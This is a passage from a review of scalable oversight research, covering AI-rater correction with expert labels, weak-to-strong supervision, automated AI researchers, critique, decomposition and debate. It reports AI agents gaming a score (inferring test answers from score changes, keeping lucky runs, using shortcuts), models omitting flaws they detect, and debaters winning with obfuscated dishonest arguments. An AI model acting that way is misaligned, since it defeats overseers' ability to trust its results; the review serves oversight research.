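| | Expert approves | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI approves | 345 | 55 |
| AI rejects | 15 | 85 |

The AI rater approved 400 of the 500 (80%) and the experts 360 (72%), so the AI rater is too generous by 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 79% − 8%, or 71%. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

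1.96 × √(Var(AI − expert)/n + Var(AI)/N)

where n is 500, N is 100,000 and Var is the variance. The first variance is 0.134 and the second is 0.166, which gives an interval of 71% ± 3.2 points. The experts' labels alone would give 72% ± 3.9 points, and the developer would need about 750 of them to match the narrower interval. The AI labels alone would give 79% ± 0.3 points, which looks very precise but is probably about 8 points too high.

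Treating AI labels as true produces this kind of false precision in practice. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems using scores from a language model. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting the scores with human judgments brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human judgments alone. On small samples, a standard significance test was overconfident even after correction, so they offer a more cautious one.

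A later version of the method gives AI labels less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which narrows the interval to ± 3.0 points. Matching that with expert labels alone would take about 835 of them, so using 500 saves roughly 40%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of expert labels saved is about the square of the correlation between AI and expert labels, provided the AI labels greatly outnumber the expert ones. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 saves about 81% of expert labels and a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%.

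High agreement between an AI rater and experts doesn't guarantee that far fewer expert labels will be needed. The AI rater in the example agrees with the experts on 86% of outputs, but the squared correlation between its ratings and theirs is only 0.40. Reducing the number of expert labels is harder when the developer is testing one of the best models available, because no stronger model can judge it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a related correction and finds that expert labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate. In that analysis, AI labels help most when the judge is accurate and about half the outputs are acceptable.

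### What the sample has to look like

The correction works only if the outputs that experts check come from the same population as those the AI rater judges alone, and if the AI rater didn't train on the experts' labels. If experts check only short outputs, on which the AI rater is too generous by 2 points, the example's estimate will be 77% instead of 71%, and the confidence interval won't reveal the mistake. Skipping hard cases causes a similar error, and experts do skip them, as Philipp and colleagues' physicians did.

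A random sample can waste expert time on outputs that the AI rater already judges well. One remedy is to divide the outputs into groups and sample within each. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) found that this can give substantially narrower confidence intervals.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) combines the correction with routing. An expert is more likely to check outputs on which the AI rater reports low confidence, but every output has some chance of selection. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, an expert might check half of the unsure cases and one in 20 of the sure ones. The expert would then make 950 checks and find, on average, 200 mistakes among the unsure cases and 22.5 among the sure ones. Each mistake counts as two if it was an unsure case and as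 20 if it was a sure one, so the estimated total is 400 + 450 = 850, the correct number. The estimate remains unbiased even if the AI rater's confidence is misleading, because the developer knows each output's chance of selection.

A developer who checks the results after every few labels and stops when they look good can't rely on an ordinary 95% confidence interval. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method for choosing which outputs people check and computing intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops.

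### What each method saves and assumes

The savings below aren't directly comparable, because some methods produce labels for training and prediction-powered inference produces only an average.

| Method | Saving in expert judgments | What it assumes about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a proxy on critiques | 3 to 20 times fewer gradings | Can explain verdicts consistently, round after round |
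| Routing | Depends on how well the router finds AI mistakes | Judges the selected cases better than the AI rater |
| SOLiD | 18,000 labels instead of 120,000 in the example | Can recognise lies that fool the cheap labeller |
| SOLiD-Defer | No expert labels after training the detector | Can supply known lies like those the model will tell |
| Prediction-powered inference | About 40% in the example | Can judge a representative sample, including hard cases |

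Fine-tuning a proxy is the best-supported method for training on work like research plans, provided experts can write thousands of critiques. Routing needs less from each expert but leaves in the training data the mistakes the AI rater makes with high confidence. SOLiD is suitable only where the developer has representative examples of lies and can test for evasion separately. Prediction-powered inference can't identify which of the 100,000 outputs are bad, so it can't replace these methods in training or be used to approve individual outputs in deployment.

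A developer who updates a proxy has to keep checking whether quality has started to fall, and prediction-powered inference could still reduce the number of expert gradings in each check. The developer would have to measure the correction again every time, because training changes the proxy's errors. The saving would also shrink as over-optimisation set in. Ye and Benton found that the proxy's agreement with the expert declined during training. If the correlation fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the share of labels saved would fall from 49% to 9%.

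All these methods treat the expert's verdict as correct, so an expert's systematic mistakes bias the results. If experts wrongly approve 5% of all outputs and never wrongly reject one, prediction-powered inference will overestimate the share of acceptable outputs by about 5 percentage points. Adding a million AI labels will narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

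## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model?

Making limited expert feedback go further only helps if the expert is right. Weak-to-strong supervision is a proposal for the harder case where the supervisor knows less than the model and gets many labels wrong. The hope is that a strong model trained on these labels will outperform its supervisor at the task.

Burns and colleagues argued in 2023 that a weaker supervisor could train a stronger model, even though the training rewards the model for matching its supervisor, mistakes included. Their reason was that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training on text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to show the model which task to do, and labels with many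 mistakes may be good enough for that.

### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model, the teacher, in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the teacher on half of a dataset with correct labels, then had it label the other half. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. A copy of the larger model trained on correct labels provided the performance ceiling used to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR). All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest.

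The students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 when the gap was small | Training models of intermediate size in between |
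| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to imitate the chatbot conversations |

Results were worst on predicting preferences, the reward model's task in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques. They left open why preference prediction went so much worse than the language questions.

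PGR can also be positive when training has made the student worse, because it compares the student with its teacher and not with the student's own performance before training. In chess, some strong models did worse after learning from a much weaker teacher than they did with no fine-tuning.

The largest improvement came from a change to the training target called the confidence loss. The student trains towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer:

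target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards "true" even though the teacher's estimate favoured "false". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the two models were close in size, it did slightly worse than plain training.

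The confidence loss helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. It also requires knowing roughly what share of answers should be "true". Burns and colleagues set the rounding so that half the examples in each batch counted as true, which suited their balanced datasets. A developer looking for rare security flaws would have to estimate that share from the teacher's unreliable labels.

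### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose the right answer to 100 similar questions is "yes", and the teacher gets 30 of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't tell from a question whether its label is wrong. Its best prediction is a 70% chance of "yes" for every question, so it gets all 100 right by choosing the more likely answer. If the teacher is still 70% accurate but its mistakes are all on the 30 longest questions, the student can learn to answer "no" to long questions and get the same 30 wrong.

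Burns and colleagues used artificial teachers to test whether a student improves less on its teacher when the teacher is easy to copy. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could predict the teacher's answers, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's verdict to the text of every question, which made copying trivial. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

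EleutherAI points out, in describing its own experiments, that the method therefore depends on the student not fitting the labels too well. When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student improve and then get worse during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language questions by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

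Later theoretical work supports this explanation in networks much simpler than language models. It divides a teacher's error into variance, which would change if the teacher had trained on a different sample, and bias, which would not. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that if the teacher is poorly tuned and its error is mostly variance, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. If the error is mostly bias, this is possible only in some settings. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that the student filters out much of the teacher's noise but inherits its error in full on the patterns the student learns. The student is also limited by anything the teacher cannot represent.

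The student's improvement over its teacher can be large under favourable conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, describe a case where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations researchers have given for why a student doesn't copy all of the teacher's errors, including the student's greater capacity, stronger constraints on its training, and stopping that training early. The paper then studies a case where the student improves without any of them.

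The most accurate teacher may not be the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows, in a simplified setting, that a teacher's usefulness depends on which of its errors the student picks up, and that weighting several teachers by accuracy alone can give very poor results. A teacher whose mistakes the student wouldn't make is more useful than an equally accurate one that shares the student's weaknesses.

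Training a strong student to imitate a weak teacher can make the student worse, because it copies the teacher's limitations. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid this. The method compares two weak models, one of which is better at the skill being taught, and applies only the difference between them to the student's own starting model.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

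In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task that had the worst results in the 2023 experiments.

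Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents proposed methods, trained models, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score.

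The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR only about three times the human result. During development, requiring the agents to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing also made them less effective. They did better when they could run a small experiment first and drop an idea that failed.

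The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and learn about the test data from each score, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects repeated selection on the same test. Results on other tasks are better evidence of what the agents discovered.

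### How one of the methods works

EM Posterior, one of the agents' methods, reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that could be wrong and weighs it against the student's own prediction.

First, the untrained student chooses between answers A and B under three differently worded prompts, each with the answers in both orders, which gives six predictions per pair. Their average shows which answer the student favours, and their spread shows how stable that preference is.

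The method then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of pair, using the teacher's confidence, the student's predictions and whether the two agree. Because there are no correct labels to compare with, it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most probable, using the student's predictions as a rough guide to the truth.

Bayes' rule combines the two sources:

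odds that A is better = student's odds for A × (chance the teacher picks A if A is better / chance the teacher picks A if B is better)

Suppose the student's predictions give A a 20% chance of being better, which is odds of 0.25, but the teacher picks A. On similar pairs, the teacher picks A 60% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these rates, 1.5, gives 0.375, so the new label gives A a 27% chance of being better and still favours B, even though the teacher picked A. If the two rates were 95% and 5%, the ratio would be 19 and the new label would give A an 83% chance.

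Finally, the student trains on the new labels. Its improved predictions go back into the calculation to produce another set of labels, and the cycle repeats once more. The method can fail if the student's first predictions are barely better than guesses, because they can't correct the teacher's errors. It can also fail if those predictions are confidently wrong, because they will override the teacher's correct labels.

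### Do the methods transfer?

Anthropic tried the agents' two best methods on tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop them, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still about double the human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's unaided predictions, which were much worse for code.

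The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this result to the student's initial predictions, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, and letting it reason first might have worked better. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as EM Posterior, which is not the method that reached 0.97. That method remains untested at production scale.

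### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by which AI model had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others. Agents also kept only the luckiest of many training runs and inferred test answers from small changes in the score.

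None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions didn't reliably expose the problem, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those questions too.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. To do this, people had to inspect the methods as well as the results, because a high score could come from a good method or a shortcut. So far, Wen and colleagues have spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with the ideas themselves, but they expect methods to become harder to understand if developers optimise only for the score.

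In August 2026, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, added more safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. They had to raise the models' scores on public tests without lowering the models' general ability. The agents never saw the test examples, and a separate model read each method's code before it could run. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. They also improved results on a hidden test for all ten behaviours, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating.

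The hidden tests are the stronger evidence, because the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour and the best score is probably partly luck. Another version of the paper has a more cautious and accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The study shows that agents can improve behaviour that developers already know how to measure. It doesn't test weak supervision, because it used benchmarks instead of a weak teacher.

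### Does this resemble people supervising stronger AI?

Burns and colleagues raised several doubts about their own use of a small model to represent a human supervisor. The first is that a human's mistakes may be easier for the student to copy. A future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong, while the students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging but may not hold when the teacher is human. If it doesn't, the method could do badly, as it did in the test where copying was trivial.

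The tasks were also familiar, since the students had probably read simple science questions and their answers during their original training, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in human writing. An experiment with images partly addresses this objection. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a student built on a model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability that nobody demonstrated to the student. Still, people can easily recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment is weak evidence about knowledge that people lack.

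The most serious difference is that the researchers knew the right answers. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks. The automated researchers depended even more on correct labels, because every score they received was based on those labels. A developer can instead use a sample labelled by experts, but only for work that experts can judge. For other work, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, no one can directly measure whether training has carried over to the task.

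Failures in that situation could go unnoticed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, which use correct labels only for easier questions or not at all. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

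Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, so their evidence is indirect. But the confidence loss and EM Posterior also rely on the student's own predictions. If the student's strongest association is with political leaning, either method could reinforce that association, and a developer without correct labels would see only that the model was confident and consistent.

Supporters reply that weak-to-strong training may not have to bridge the whole gap between people and a superintelligence. The essay *Alignment is not solved*, by a researcher at Anthropic, argues that people only need to align an AI researcher about as capable as themselves, whose work they can still read. That AI could then work on aligning stronger systems. Anthropic suggests that if AI agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train AI to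 evaluate research that has no clear measure of success.

This plan works only if a method that succeeds on measurable tasks also succeeds on unmeasurable ones, and no PGR score can confirm that it does. The same essay reports that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, even though they focused their scalable oversight work on such tasks for much of 2025. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to justify relying on such training. One is a theory that predicts how training on one task will affect another, but the existing theory of weak-to-strong training covers only much simpler models. The other is to help people judge the difficult work better, so that they can check what the student has learned.

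## Can AI help people judge work they could not judge alone?

A reviewer can often confirm a mistake they would never have found alone. An engineer may overlook a wrong unit on page 40 of a report but need only a minute to check it after hearing the page number. Most proposals for supervising work that is too hard for a person to check alone have AI do the searching and leave the person a smaller judgment. A critique model lists the flaws in an output, decomposition divides the work into parts that a person can judge, and debate has two models look for weak points in each other's answers. These methods don't help if the remaining judgment is still too hard, or if the person simply believes the AI.

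### Critique

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviewed code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, and for each bug wrote the comment a good reviewer would have made. OpenAI then used RLHF to train a model from the GPT-4 family to write such comments. Because the researchers knew where the inserted bugs were, they could count how many the critic found.

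Raters preferred CriticGPT's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its more thorough critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones, a trade-off that OpenAI could adjust but not remove. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

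The right balance between finding more bugs and making fewer false reports depends on how much harm a false report does. Suppose a program has ten bugs. A cautious critic reports five of them and one invented bug, while a thorough critic reports eight and twelve invented ones. If each report takes five minutes to check, the cautious list takes 30 minutes and the thorough one 100, so finding three more bugs takes another 70 minutes. That time is well spent on software that sets drug doses. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can tell a real bug from an invented one. A reviewer who can't will reject good work because of invented bugs, and a more thorough critic will report more of those.

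If a model lists no flaws, that is also only weak evidence that the work is good. In an earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found signs that even large models detect problems that they leave out of their critiques.

### Decomposition

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains models to help a person evaluate another model's work. Someone training a model to write novels can't read thousands of drafts, but they can first train simpler models to summarise a plot, check it for contradictions and assess the prose. A person can judge how well a model does each of these tasks directly. They then use these models to evaluate the drafts and train the novel-writing model, which can in turn help evaluate work on a harder task.

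In amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. In the next round, the person can consult a more capable model and so answer harder questions with the same effort.

Small errors can build up in both methods. If every question splits into five and the process goes four levels deep, the final answer depends on 625 smaller ones. Even if each is right 99.9% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 625 are right is only 54%. Whether one wrong answer matters depends on the task, because a summary can still be useful with a few mistakes, while a single mistake can invalidate a proof.

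In 2021, OpenAI tested decomposition, which splits a task into smaller parts, by having a model summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, until one summary remained. People could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books, and many read more like lists of events than coherent summaries.

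*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses decomposition before the work starts, when a user may not know how to describe what they want, and tests it on plans for websites. The system turns a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of decisions about functions, business rules and design. At each branch, the user chooses between or ranks a few options, or replies that they don't know or don't care. The system summarises the answers and revises the remaining branches to fit them. At the end, a model writes a full requirements document.

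The researchers wrote 37 target documents based on real websites and checked how many of each target's requirements appeared in the result.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, measured against free conversation with Gemini, the worst result in the table. The gain is 19% over Google's own coding tool and under 4% with Claude. Another AI model, which had the target document, simulated the users in this test. One real person tried the system on ten cases, and the match improved as they answered more questions.

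The system could also learn from its users. When the researchers trained a smaller model to avoid questions that the simulated users didn't care about, its average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the target documents raised the score to 55.9%.

This method helps people specify what they want, but it doesn't help them check the result. A user who has chosen the payment options still can't tell whether the finished code handles card numbers safely. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work.

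### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models give different answers to a question and take turns arguing before a human judge. The model the judge picks receives the reward, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The hope is that, after enough training, the best way to win will be to tell the truth.

Suppose one debater claims that a million-line program is safe, and the other denies it. The first divides the program into ten parts and claims that each is safe. The second picks the part it says contains the flaw, and they divide that part again. After six rounds they are arguing about a single line. The judge only has to understand that line and how each part fits into the one above it.

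Lying should be harder than refuting a lie because a false claim must have a flaw somewhere, and the honest debater needs to find only one. The liar has to defend every part the opponent might pick, often with further lies. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, this is a large advantage. A judge with limited time can settle problems in a class called NP by checking a written proof from one adviser. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose full solutions may be too long to write down.

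The 2018 paper also included a small test in which a program had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels each. It was correct 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, each to support its own answer, accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Real models don't play perfectly, so researchers have to test whether lying is harder for them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges best when they defended what they believed. But they sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the side they didn't believe. A judge who rewards polish could therefore undo the honest side's advantage.

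### Flaws that neither debater can find

The argument for debate assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in the other side's argument. In early experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving described the results in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Barnes found several ways to win dishonestly and changed the rules to stop all but one, which no rule change could fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, without either side knowing where. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake could point to it.

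Large numbers provide an example of these obfuscated arguments. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, and finding the divisors may be practically impossible. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime and supports this with 1,000 claims, each stating that no divisor lies in a certain range. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which, and a judge who examines one claim at random will probably find nothing wrong.

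*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes new rules under which the opponent estimates the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to name the false one. If the liar can't tell which of the 1,000 claims is false either, the opponent can safely give them all the same estimate, such as 99.9%. The liar can't win by challenging an estimate, because it doesn't know which one is wrong. Together, the estimates imply one false claim among the 1,000 on average, which is enough to doubt a conclusion that needs them all to be true.

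The proof that honesty wins under these rules holds only if very small changes in the estimates don't change the main answer. Many real arguments may not meet that condition. Irving said in the interview that the field still has no good solution, and that the same problem could affect amplification and constitutional AI once models exceed what people can supervise.

### What happens when judges watch debates

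Most experiments have used reading questions about a story that the debaters can see and the judge can't, which makes the judge artificially weaker. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer such questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where debaters could support their arguments with quotations that the system checked against the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

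A judge may need help because it can't see the relevant text or because it is less capable than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations with model judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When the judge couldn't see the text, debate beat answering alone. The results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. A person supervising a superhuman model would be closer to this second situation, so the large gains on reading questions probably overstate how much debate would help them.

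Debate did consistently better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer chosen at random. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same when people judged claims about COVID-19, including people who were initially sceptical of mainstream views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. AI judges that imitated these people were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

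*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the largest recent set of experiments on human and model judges, five with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. People's answers improved after debates. For weaker models, the effect ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy, and in most settings they did not gain as much as people did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges, so the effect probably depends on the task and models. A developer who wants to train on millions of debates will need AI judges, and can't assume they will respond to debate as people do.

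Current debates are also short. Irving says models' accuracy falls after a few turns, while people can argue for hours. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the long, detailed debates the theory describes.

### Does honesty earn a higher reward?

A judge can be accurate without giving a model any reason to be honest. Suppose a model answers 90% of two-choice questions correctly and its judge always believes it. The judge is right 90% of the time, but the model would earn the same reward for lying. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery proposed a measure of this problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), called the agent score difference:

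agent score difference = average score for arguing the truth − average score for arguing a falsehood

If acceptance by the judge scores 1 and rejection scores 0, the difference between the average scores of true and false answers is 1 − 1 = 0 with the trusting judge. If a more sceptical judge accepts 70% of true answers and 45% of false ones, and chooses the alternative when rejecting an answer, the difference is 0.25, so training on this judge's scores would push the model towards the truth. But when 90% of the model's answers are true, this judge is right only 68.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.55). The trusting judge is therefore better for someone who only needs answers today, while the sceptical judge is better for training a model whose honesty is uncertain.

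The measure works only if the questions have known answers and the falsehoods are as persuasive as those a model would learn to produce during training. A model that was only instructed to argue for the wrong answer may do so less persuasively, which would make the difference look larger than it is.

### Which help is useful to a rater?

Simpler help can be valuable for work that experts could judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from more careful raters. An AI rater searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

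The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose a cut-off that worked well on the same sentences.

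They then gave people different kinds of help, with about 72 people in each of ten groups. Only search results with selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, people with the quotations did no worse than people without help.

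People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-turn debate, made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong, and people may have ignored the arguments.

Combining the quotations, majority voting and the AI's confident verdicts produced 91.3% accuracy, up from 89.3%. Some of the increase may be due to practice, because the assisted ratings came after the unassisted ones and people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a final round, people without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. In that round, the quotations no longer helped, and the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. The AI's confident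 verdicts also contained about 125 mistakes that nobody reviewed, roughly three-quarters of the errors remaining in the best set of labels.

### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research company Modulo Research, found less benefit from AI help on harder questions. It began with the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outscored both the model and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best.

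Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and copies a model that is right on 70% of the others will score 76% without catching any of the model's mistakes. The message counts alone don't prove this, because difficult questions could lead to both longer chats and more errors. The stories, which participants had no time to finish reading, showed no such pattern.

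In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model's accuracy.

People had more time and better sources in the main experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking that answer.

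People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so sixteen hours of research per person produced no gain. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse, but the remaining 39 showed no such difference. Experts who reviewed the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions on them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

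Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's answer didn't prevent this bias. After their research, people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but the difference was too small to improve their scores.

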